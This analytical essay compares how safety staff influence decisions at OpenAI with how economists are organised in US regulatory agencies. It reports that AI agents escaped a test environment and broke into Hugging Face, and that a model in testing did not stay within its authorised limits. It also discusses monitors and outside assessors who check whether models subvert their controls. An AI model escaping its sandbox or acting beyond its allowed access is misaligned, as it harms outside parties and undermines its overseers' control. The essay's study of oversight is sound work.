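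The wording of the promise matters because AI companies' computing power grows quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 400 two years later. A fifth of the first amount is 20 units, only 5 per cent of the later total. Transformer describes the promise as 20 per cent of OpenAI's total, which would have been 80 units by then. An executive and a researcher could therefore disagree about what the company owed even if both knew exactly how much the team had received.

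The team's remit included asking for computing power, but OpenAI's leaders decided how to divide it among teams. The dispute is best described as a case where the team stayed within its remit and failed to influence the decision. Unlike in an ordinary budget dispute, the leaders had already agreed to the request in public. It is unclear whether that promise had any effect, since the team may have received more computing power than it would have without it, even if it received less than it expected.

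After Leike and Sutskever left in May 2024, OpenAI closed the Superalignment team and said it was integrating the team's members more deeply across its research. This moved OpenAI from a functional organisation towards a divisional one. Under Hammond's model, fewer disagreements between safety researchers and other researchers would then reach the chief executive.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

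In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are AI systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves. Months earlier, two employees had emailed senior executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result. This account comes from a New York Times investigation, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

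This is the strongest public example of an AI developer neglecting a warning, because reporters saw the messages and the executives' reasons were about the schedule. According to the employees, the warning did not affect the decision. It is unknown whether they were acting within their remit, because they stayed anonymous and their jobs are not public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article disclosed.

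On 29 October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the records (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). This result supports the two employees, but the replay probably overstates how well monitoring would have worked at the time. OpenAI designed the new monitors after learning how the attack happened, and the ones it could have installed in the spring might have missed it.

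The case is also a poor guide to how executives usually respond. Suppose they receive 50 warnings in a year, act on 35 and set aside 15, and one of those 15 concerns something that later goes badly wrong. Reporters will look for that one, and their readers will see only a warning that executives ignored. The other 14 attract no interest because nothing happened, and acting on the other 35 may have prevented incidents that nobody will ever hear about.

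### The August pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It said it was changing its safety practices because of the attack on Hugging Face and because an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

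The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until the company had specified safeguards good enough for the Critical level. An evaluator who reported that Astra might have reached that level was doing an assigned job, and the report had large consequences because of a rule the company had adopted a year earlier. The evaluators would have gone beyond their remit if, for example, they had set a test's pass mark to force a pause they wanted for another reason. Nothing in the public accounts suggests that they did.

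The rule's effect is hard to separate from that of the attack, which might have led to a pause without any report on Astra. The rule was also OpenAI's own, and the company could end a halt by specifying the missing safeguards. OpenAI restarted the training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), and on 1 September it classed Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. Whoever judged the new safeguards sufficient therefore affected the length of the pause at least as much as the people who tested the model.

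### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to make public in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) said that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. An agent asked to repair one program might, for instance, change the settings of another that it had not been given access to. Reuters relied on the Wall Street Journal, while DT Next attributes the announcement to OpenAI itself, which cited security concerns its researchers had raised.

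Companies employ safety evaluators to test models and report such behaviour. If executives cancelled the release because of the test results, the evaluators had a great deal of influence within their remit but no visible influence beyond it. Such a decision can follow the procedure even if it is expensive and surprising.

This case is easier to judge than most because the planned October release shows what OpenAI intended before the decision. The test results are the most obvious explanation for its change of mind, but there are other possible explanations. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet and that it was pausing the training of its most advanced models. Its executives also knew that another attack would bring more attention from Congress and the press. They might have delayed the release even if the results had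 been better, or released the model despite the same results without these other pressures.

OpenAI also had reason to credit its researchers, since a company accused of ignoring warnings benefits from showing that it listened to one. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendation would help to show whether the researchers influenced the decision to delay, especially if the group sent it before executives had discussed a delay. If executives had decided to delay before asking for a summary of the risks, the researchers would have supplied a justification, like the economists who prepared "nice neat packaging" for regulations.

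Accounts differ on how long the wider pause lasted. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *三名被解雇的 OpenAI 安全研究员否认泄密，怀疑因推动 AI 透明度被针对* that OpenAI had resumed training in early October. But on 29 October, members of Congress asked the company to maintain its pause on its most capable models. Both could be correct if OpenAI had restarted only some of its training.

### Pacing the Frontier

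In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, described it as asking the US government to pace AI development. In a post quoted by the newsletter thezvi, she wrote that she had signed with 1,385 others, and guessed that this was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier companies.

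Setting the pace of a whole industry is outside the job of almost everyone who works in it, including the safety evaluators who signed the letter. Like the 2023 letter, this one relied on publicity and the number of people who signed, but its signatories had much less bargaining power. If all of them had resigned, the companies would still have had about nine-tenths of their staff. The signatories were also asking for something that no single board could grant.

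Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, endorsed the concept of pacing about two months later, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September with a public warning that AI might wipe out humanity. On 12 September Altman said OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. Such access could help outsiders judge whether a company is moving too fast, but it doesn't slow development by itself.

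The letter may have influenced the executives, but the order of events also fits other explanations. In late August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published a report on how hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in the attack. Coxon called that report "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment", and his resignation drew far more public attention. The letter, the resignation and the executives' statements could all have been responses to the same attack. A dated record showing that an executive opposed any slowdown in June and changed position after reading the letter, but before Coxon resigned, would be stronger evidence of influence.

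The letter may have had a subtler effect through its vocabulary. Wang coined the term "pacing", according to a later letter she wrote with two colleagues. An executive who uses the word has accepted that speed is a safety question as well as a commercial one, which is the kind of change Abbott described in disputes between professions. But a company can also use a popular word to sound responsive while choosing the measures it prefers. One could tell the difference by checking whether executives later postponed any particular training run to keep to a slower pace, with no attack or failed test to explain the delay.

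### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The reason for the dismissals has been in dispute since then.

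A later Wall Street Journal article, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, gives the most detailed account of what came before. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this "chain of thought" for signs of misbehaviour. In the summer of 2026, Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people could not read. Balesni said he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive. He also said that, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

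On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. According to Balesni, OpenAI began a leak investigation and suspected Greenblatt was the source. Its security staff questioned the three, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. About a week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

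OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it dismissed violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the breach went beyond what the three had described, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The company told NPR, as KJZZ reported, that each researcher had broken policies more than once and that the problem was not limited to their work with an outside evaluation group. It also said that Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. OpenAI did not publish the specific violations.

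The three denied sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denied being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, verbally and without details, that it dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added in the post, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking. Balesni wrote that the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above the company's near-term interests, according to the Associated Press (2026).

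Wang said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked it to remove the access nearly a year before. In September she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said that it had no problem with the access itself. That leaves its complaint unclear, because having access to an inbox is different from reading a message in it.

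#### What the three had been assigned to do

Korbak's assignment clearly included talking to METR, which had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the records of the attack. His choice of Signal concerns how he did that work. A company can assign an employee a conversation and still forbid him to use a particular channel for it, so Korbak can't fully answer a complaint about unapproved messages by saying that talking to METR was his job. But even if he broke a messaging rule, that wouldn't show that he had tried to influence decisions outside his remit.

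Korbak may have influenced how much METR could see. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to protect the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. OpenAI eventually allowed a limited inquiry, though it might have allowed the same one without him. His argument went beyond his assignment if OpenAI had asked him only to pass on technical information, but not if it had asked him to make the inquiry work.

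Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, so his proposal seems to have been within his remit. But a ban on a whole class of model designs would affect OpenAI's main research decisions, which were not his to make. He took the proposal to people who could make those decisions, as an adviser ordinarily would. The three wrote in their joint letter that they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. Emails confirming this would considerably weaken any suggestion that they had acted on their own authority.

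Wang's part in "Pacing the Frontier" was outside her job, as was every other signatory's. OpenAI did not cite it as a reason for dismissing her. More than a thousand other people signed, so her signature alone probably doesn't explain the dismissal, although she, unlike most of them, had coined the letter's main term.

#### Testing the two explanations

More than one of these explanations could be true. All three might have broken a real rule, and OpenAI might have enforced it more strictly against them because they were troublesome. Their advocacy could also have led to their dismissals even if OpenAI did not intend to punish it. A leak investigation naturally starts with employees who talk to outsiders, and safety researchers who work with auditors do so more than most. If one in five employees had broken a messaging rule, but investigators checked only the phones of people who talk to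 auditors, they would find violations only in that group.

The best evidence would be a comparison with other employees. Suppose that OpenAI found similar breaches by ten people who had never criticised its safety practices, and dismissed eight of them. Dismissing the three would then look like the normal penalty. If it had dismissed none of the ten, the company's explanation would be hard to believe. OpenAI may have some of this information, because its investigators questioned other people in the same inquiry, but it generally keeps individual employment matters private.

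Past dismissals are weaker evidence of retaliation than they seem. OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has claimed that this was a pretext and that he had angered the company by taking security concerns to its board. Two disputed cases make a pattern of retaliation somewhat more likely, but they would also be unsurprising at a company that guards its secrets closely and employs many outspoken researchers.

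Even Balesni expressed some doubt, writing in late October that part of him wished it had been just a badly run investigation by tired and suspicious people (The Hans India, *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*). Such an investigation would explain the abruptness and the vague reasons without either a serious breach or a plan to silence anyone.

#### Effects on the people who stayed

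Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His evidence is second-hand and he has an interest in the dispute, but the fear would be reasonable whatever OpenAI's motive was, because employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure they are following it themselves. They may avoid outside evaluators altogether, and safety staff would then lose one of their more useful sources of influence, their ties to people in other organisations. In their letter, the three asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside groups.

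OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside assessors and on keeping models monitorable. The three had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it did not. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four embedded assessors, including METR, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though critics found the terms much narrower than Altman's promise. He had made that promise before the dismissals, so the agreements are weak evidence that the letter persuaded anyone. The publicity might still have made it harder for OpenAI to leave METR out.

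Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it a reason for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns, and wanted answers by 13 November. Constantin notes their complaint that OpenAI's reply to a previous letter from Congress had not mentioned the two employees' earlier warnings about monitoring.

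### Warnings that stay private

Almost everything known about these cases became public because someone was angry, a machine did something alarming, or a company wanted credit. A successful private warning usually involves none of these. If an evaluator tells a research manager that a planned test is unsafe and the manager changes it, there may be no record beyond a few messages. The same is true if the manager talks the evaluator out of the concern, or if the evaluator expects a refusal and never mentions it.

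These missing cases could show that safety staff have more or less influence than the public cases suggest. OpenAI's executives may have accepted dozens of warnings in the months before they set aside the two that the New York Times reported. Or the two employees may have been unusual only in putting their concerns in writing. Outsiders therefore can't use the public cases to estimate what share of warnings succeed, or to tell whether safety staff at OpenAI have more influence than those at Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A company with few public disputes might listen well, or its employees might be more afraid to talk.

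Some of the missing evidence exists. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI documents the reports sent to its Safety Advisory Group and the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An outside researcher with those files and the dates of leadership's decisions could study model releases roughly as Coate and his colleagues studied mergers. The most useful releases to study would be those where the group recommended stronger safeguards after leadership had announced a launch date.

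## Organisational designs that limit or channel staff influence

The transport board could have kept footbridges on its agenda by telling its secretary to list every scheme, whether or not it had a cost estimate. This would have reduced the analyst's influence beyond her remit without changing her estimates. If engineers had been altering her figures, the board could have protected her advice within her remit by asking her to send the figures directly to the board. Some designs both limit influence beyond a remit and protect advice within it, but others achieve one by weakening the other.

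### Separate units and mixed units

*The Economics of Organizing Economists* (Luke Froeb, Paul Pautler and Lars-Hendrik Röller, 2009) compares functional organisation in antitrust agencies, where economists have their own office, with divisional organisation, where they work in the same divisions as the lawyers who investigate cases.

Economists in a mixed division learn early which questions a case depends on and can answer them quickly. But, as in Hammond's model, the division sends up a single recommendation. In Ellig and colleagues' summary of the argument, a separate office is likely to produce better analysis and get it to the decision-makers, because its head reports directly to them, but its work may be less relevant to the decision.

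Froeb and his co-authors wrote that a single recommendation is not a "sufficient statistic" for the separate views of economists and lawyers. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps all the information in the data that is relevant to a question. For example, the number of heads in 100 tosses is enough to estimate how biased a coin is, because the order of the tosses adds nothing. A division's recommendation usually leaves out information that is relevant to the decision.

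| Merger | Lawyers' estimate of the chance of winning | Economists' estimate of the harm to consumers | Expected benefit of suing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hospitals | 80% | $25 million | $20 million |
| Two airlines | 20% | $100 million | $20 million |

A division head would make the same recommendation, to sue, in both the hospital case and the airline case. A commissioner who worried about losing in court might want to sue the hospitals and negotiate with the airlines, but she would need both sets of estimates to see why the cases should be treated differently.

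This argument assumes that she has time to read them. A commissioner with 40 cases and one free afternoon may prefer a single recommendation, and may be right to. The argument is also theoretical, and the three people making it had some stake in the answer, because Froeb and Pautler had helped to run a separate economics office at the FTC and Röller had helped to run one at the European Commission. Some independent support comes from the agency economists who described pressure from the managers who appraised them.

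The organisation chart does not fully determine how people work together. In *Reinventing Rationality* (1991), a study of regulatory analysis in the US government, the law professor Thomas McGarity described four models of how analysts take part in writing a rule:

- **Team:** economists, lawyers, engineers and rule-writers work on the rule together from the beginning and try to agree.
- **Hierarchical:** one office prepares the rule and its analysis, and drafts go up through that office's managers.
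- **Outside adviser:** analysts in another office give their views to the decision-maker separately.
- **Adversarial:** the analysts and the rule-writers argue against each other in front of the decision-maker.

An agency with a separate economics office can still assign its economists to teams. This involves them before anyone has chosen an option, but team members may compromise on a disagreement that the agency's head would have wanted to hear about. Teamwork also makes influence beyond a remit hard to trace. After six months of shared meetings, an economist may have shaped the legal strategy and a lawyer the cost estimates, and they may not remember who suggested what.

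The adversarial model keeps those contributions separate, but it takes longer and gives each side a reason to overstate its case and hide information from the other. Some FTC lawyers, for example, hid information from economists who might recommend against their cases.

### The Federal Communications Commission's economics office

In 2018 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, moved economists from units they shared with other professions into a separate office. It had about 60 economists, compared with roughly 600 lawyers and 300 engineers. Before the change, most of the economists worked in bureaus that each dealt with one industry, such as media or wireless, and most of their managers were not economists. The larger bureaus had chief economists, but the other economists did not report to them. In 2017 the commission's chairman,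 Ajit Pai, complained that the agency sidelined its economists and made little use of cost-benefit analysis.

Pai's staff set up a working group of four economists and three lawyers, who conducted 32 interviews with people at the agency and 48 with former leaders and outside experts. In January 2018 the commissioners voted to create an Office of Economics and Analytics, which opened that December after the agency had moved about 100 employees. The order gave the office three duties that matter here:

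1. It prepares a cost-benefit analysis of every rule that would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year.
2. It confirms that it has reviewed each proposed rule before the agency releases it.
3. It comments on significant economic questions in any action proposed to the commissioners.

By long custom, the FCC general counsel's office signs off on items before the commissioners vote, so a bureau can't leave the lawyers out. The economists later got a comparable right to review and advise. A cover memo on each item now states whether it raises significant economic issues and whether the economics office thinks the draft deals with them satisfactorily. The commissioners can still approve a draft that the economists consider poor, but they will know about the objection.

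This kind of memo gives economists less say than one that recommends for or against a proposal, as FTC economists' memos do. An economist who writes that a draft leaves out the cost to rural customers has identified a gap in the analysis. If she writes that the commissioners should reject the draft, she has also decided how much weight that cost should get against everything else. Froeb and his co-authors wanted economists to write their own recommendations, and the FCC's working group agreed. Recommendations make economists' objections harder to miss, but they also have economists do more of the commissioners' job.

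#### Reviewing everything, then less

The order clearly required the office to review rules, but was unclear about which other items it should see. The chairman's office decided to have it review anything that came up for a vote, which could mean two dozen items in a month. Some of these had no obvious economic content, such as a fine for a company that had failed to light a radio tower properly.

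Reviewing tower fines looks wasteful, but somebody first has to know which items are safe to skip. Suppose that a review takes two days, and that an economic problem missed at this stage takes 40 days to repair later. If q is the share of routine-looking items that contain such a problem, reviewing all of them saves time when

40q > 2

or when q is more than 5 per cent. Nobody at the FCC could have known q at the start, because most of its economists had seen only their own bureau's work. Ellig and colleagues report that other staff were sometimes surprised to learn that their work involved economics at all. Suppose that a year of reviews then shows that only one tower fine in 100 has an economic problem. Each review of a fine costs two days and saves an average of 0.4, so the office can stop doing them.

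The FCC followed roughly this path. During 2019 its economics office agreed to review items less formally if they clearly raised no economic issues, or if a statute left no alternatives to compare. It told the bureau concerned when an item qualified, and the bureau could then move it along faster.

The sequence also dealt with a conflict of interest. Economists know best which items need an economist, but they might define their remit too widely, while bureaus that wanted to avoid scrutiny might define it too narrowly. Reviewing everything was a burden for both, so they had a reason to agree on what to leave out.

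#### Independence and isolation

The reorganisation placed nearly all the economists under managers who were also economists and who now judged their work. The formal rules on their pay and promotion did not change. One economist told an interviewer in 2019, "Now I'm much freer to speak my own mind."

The office's leaders also limited this freedom by requiring analysis to respect the law and the commission's authority. An economist could not easily use a review to argue that the FCC should stop applying a statute she thought harmful, as FTC economists had come close to doing with the Robinson-Patman Act.

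Critics had warned that a separate office might leave economists isolated. To prevent this, its leaders copied the bureaus' structure so that managers and staff at each level had counterparts to call. The leaders also relied on friendships from before the move. The results varied with how useful each bureau found economic advice and how well the managers got on.

The original plan was to leave the chief economists in the bureaus as links to the new economics office. The FCC instead moved them into the office, partly because economists in the bureaus might have clashed with those in the office. This probably made the office more powerful than the formal rules suggest. Bureaus have their own lawyers in addition to the general counsel's, but a bureau that disagrees with the economics office would struggle to find another economist in the agency to consult. Under Hickson's theory, a department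 this hard to replace should gain influence, including over matters it was not assigned.

The office also took over a research programme, which gives economists an open way to raise questions that no bureau has asked. FCC staff members Evan Kwerel and Alex Felker argued in a 1985 paper that the agency should auction radio licences instead of awarding them through hearings or lotteries. Congress authorised auctions in 1993, and they have since raised more than $100 billion. The paper was far from the only cause, since the economist Ronald Coase had made the basic argument in 1959 and Congress in 1993 was looking for ways to reduce the budget deficit. Still, it shows that FCC economists could develop an idea years before anyone in power wanted it, even when most of their colleagues worked in mixed units.

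#### What the FCC's experience can show

Ellig and colleagues helped to build the design they describe. Jerry Ellig had been the FCC's chief economist, Giulia McHenry led its economics office before moving to AT&T, which the FCC regulates, and Wayne Leighton works in that office. Their account is good evidence of what the FCC did and why, but weaker evidence that the design worked, because they were assessing their own work and had no similar agency to compare it with.

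They also don't report how many items changed after a review. In its first year the office reviewed every item that bureaus and other offices sent to a vote, but it could have done so without changing any of them. A researcher could compare drafts before and after the office's comments, and could also compare bureaus where economists had been influential before 2018 with bureaus that had ignored them. If the new structure mattered, decisions should have changed more in the bureaus that had ignored their economists.

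### Does structure improve the analysis?

*The Organization of Economists in Regulatory Agencies: Does Structure Matter?* (2019), by Ellig and Catherine Konieczny, took a broader look at whether the way agencies organise their economists is related to the quality of their regulatory impact analyses. The FCC's economics office published the working paper in its first year. Later in 2019, in his report for ACUS, Ellig drew on earlier empirical research and interviews to conclude that functional or hybrid organisation "may" produce more thorough and objective analysis than purely divisional organisation.

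The caution is justified, because comparisons like this contain less information than the number of analyses suggests. Analyses from the same agency tend to resemble one another, since the same people write them under the same laws. If each agency contributes m analyses out of a total of n, and ρ is the correlation between the quality of two analyses from one agency, the comparison is worth about as much as one with

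n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

unrelated analyses. With 120 analyses from 12 agencies, ten from each, and a correlation of 0.5, this is 120 / 5.5, or about 22. Collecting another ten analyses from every agency would raise it only to 23, because the study would still be comparing 12 agencies.

Even a large difference between the agencies might not come from their structure. A leader who values economics may set up a separate office, hire better economists and give them more time, and any of these could improve the analysis. A thorough analysis may also have little influence if it arrives after the agency has decided.

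Studying one agency before and after a change avoids some of these problems but introduces others. In 2012 the chief economist and the general counsel of the Securities and Exchange Commission issued a joint memo on how to do economic analysis and when to involve economists. The agency's analyses then improved significantly, according to a later study by Ellig. But a federal appeals court had struck down one of the agency's rules in 2011 for inadequate economic analysis, and fear of losing again could explain both the memo and the improvement. The Federal Communications Commission's economics office and general counsel later wrote in a similar memo that thorough analysis is often necessary to defend a rule in court.

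In December 2019 ACUS issued advice to agencies based on Ellig's report. It described three forms of organisation and deliberately endorsed none of them.

| Form | Examples | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | FCC, FTC | More objective and consistent analysis | Economists may miss important details of a rule |
| Divisional | Department of Energy | Earlier involvement and closer attention to the rule | Pressure to support the office that writes the rule |
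| Hybrid | Environmental Protection Agency, Department of Agriculture | Economists work with rule-writers, and a central office checks the result | Reporting a poor analysis to the central office may harm an economist's career |

The hybrid form depends on economists in the mixed units telling the central office about problems. If the manager who wrote a rule also decides an economist's promotion, the economist may not report problems, and the central office may see only a polished final document. ACUS therefore advised agencies, whatever else they change, to make sure that supervisors do not discourage objective analysis.

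Ellig and ACUS differed on how much power economists should have. Ellig suggested that agencies with a separate economics office could give its head sign-off on regulations and ensure that its economists could send independent recommendations to senior officials. ACUS advised only that agencies have a process for getting the economists' analysis to those officials, and that the head of the office have a way to raise concerns about the quality of the analysis with the agency's head. Under ACUS's approach, economists could warn the agency but not hold up a rule. The difference may be because ACUS did not want to give economics more or less prominence than other disciplines, and sign-off for economists alone would have given it more.

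### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

AI developers that admit outside evaluators face similar choices about what the evaluators examine, whom they talk to and who reads their conclusions. Sam Altman had promised outside evaluators at OpenAI the same access as an employee. The agreements the company signed in November 2026 begin with pilot projects, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a separate task for each of the four assessors.

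| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Only models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run |
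| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests of trained models are good enough | Selected models and staff |

The four arrangements resemble different models in McGarity's list. Goodfire's researchers work almost like members of OpenAI's team, while the other three are closer to outside advisers. An adversarial system would require someone to argue against a release in front of OpenAI's board, and none of the four has that job.

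#### Scope and time

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for subverting their controls, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project of six weeks on site. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second project of about eight weeks in early 2027 to study how test results affect decisions to release a model.

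METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR had proposed a much wider survey of misbehaviour, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was smaller. A second METR project, on OpenAI's monitoring systems, still depended on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

All this is much more than the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack got. They had six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). But thezvi points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, objected that embedded auditing works only if auditors have an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific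 job".

Korbak's objection is essentially about remits. An assessor can do a narrow task perfectly and still have no standing to raise a worse problem outside it. If METR's staff noticed a serious problem in a different training run, they would have to go beyond their assignment to pursue it. OpenAI decides what it will agree to have examined, so it has a large say in which of the assessors' concerns fall within their remit.

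The FCC started with a wide scope and narrowed it after a year, whereas OpenAI has started with a narrow one and says it expects to deepen the relationships over time. The FCC reasoned that nobody could tell beforehand where the important questions were, which seems at least as true of a new AI model. But OpenAI has a reason for caution that the FCC did not have, because a leaked training method can't be recalled, whereas an economist who reads an unnecessary file about tower lights only wastes an hour. AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This is a good argument for strict security, such as company devices that never leave the building, but a weaker one for limiting which safety questions the assessors can ask, since someone who can read the source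 code for even one training run could already do a lot of damage by leaking it.

#### Contact with employees

OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team can speak to, and the team must send follow-up questions about confidential matters through the company, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). If anyone else at OpenAI approaches the team, the team must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers OpenAI approved in advance.

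Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments help protect against blind spots. The company told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

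The right to ask for particular staff helps only if an assessor knows whom to ask for. Someone studying a training run can ask to speak to its lead engineer, but won't think to ask for a junior colleague who noticed something odd. That colleague could approach the assessor, but only with the company's knowledge, and after the October dismissals many people would probably decide against it. In Huising's study of university laboratories, safety staff who talked regularly to the people working there learned about problems that other safety staff missed. The same may be true of assessors, although OpenAI has more commercial secrets than a university laboratory.

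Restricted contact limits influence beyond the remit. An assessor who could move freely around the office might informally advise teams on matters that OpenAI never asked about, or relay one side's arguments in an internal dispute. It is debatable whether OpenAI should want to prevent this, because some of that advice might be useful.

#### Redaction and attestation

Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and one on its other three questions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. This is an improvement on a pilot in July and August 2026, in which METR and Redwood Research gave OpenAI a full 61-page report but published only a broad summary, and could not independently disclose what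 OpenAI had removed.

Information from employees has an extra restriction, which works as follows.

1. An employee tells Apollo something relevant.
2. If Apollo can establish it independently, it can publish the finding.
3. If not, it asks OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement that the information is correct.
4. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish the information, but it can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

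The procedure protects OpenAI against an employee who misremembers or exaggerates. It also protects the assessment to some extent, because refusals become public. How much a reader can learn from a refusal depends on why the company refused. If employees make 100 statements to an assessor and 80 are true, a company that rejects the 20 false ones and withholds ten true ones to protect trade secrets makes 30 refusals, a third of which concern true statements. A second company that does the same but also withholds another 20 true statements because they are embarrassing makes 50 refusals, 60 per cent of which concern true statements. A reader who hears of one refusal can't tell the two companies apart, but could begin to if the assessor published the number of requests and refusals.

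Transluce's limits are stricter in one respect, since it can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders may know least about these models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been running inside OpenAI's own tests.

#### Money and future access

An assessor that wants to keep its contract has a reason to be lenient. OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help when people move between the company and an assessor. These safeguards matter because the financial ties can be large. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information cited by thezvi, but Goodfire turned it down. METR has long refused payment from AI companies for its work, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits.

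Refusing payment doesn't remove the problem entirely, because access is also valuable. Transluce can do its second and more interesting project only if OpenAI still wants it in 2027. Transluce's staff would know this even if nobody at OpenAI threatened them. The agency economists whose managers wrote their appraisals were in a similar position.

A legal right to return would help more than any rule about fees. British company auditors are paid by the companies they audit, but the law entitles them to see the books and to demand explanations from employees. The assessors' access depends on agreements OpenAI negotiated separately with each one. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. The accord gives OpenAI a political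 reason to continue the work, but the assessors cannot enforce it.

#### How far the criticisms go

The critics are mostly right that the terms fall short of Altman's promise, since an OpenAI employee can usually talk to colleagues without first checking a list, and can read Slack. Nathan Calvin criticised METR's scope as extremely narrow but thought the projects were a reasonable first step. OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no established standards yet. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

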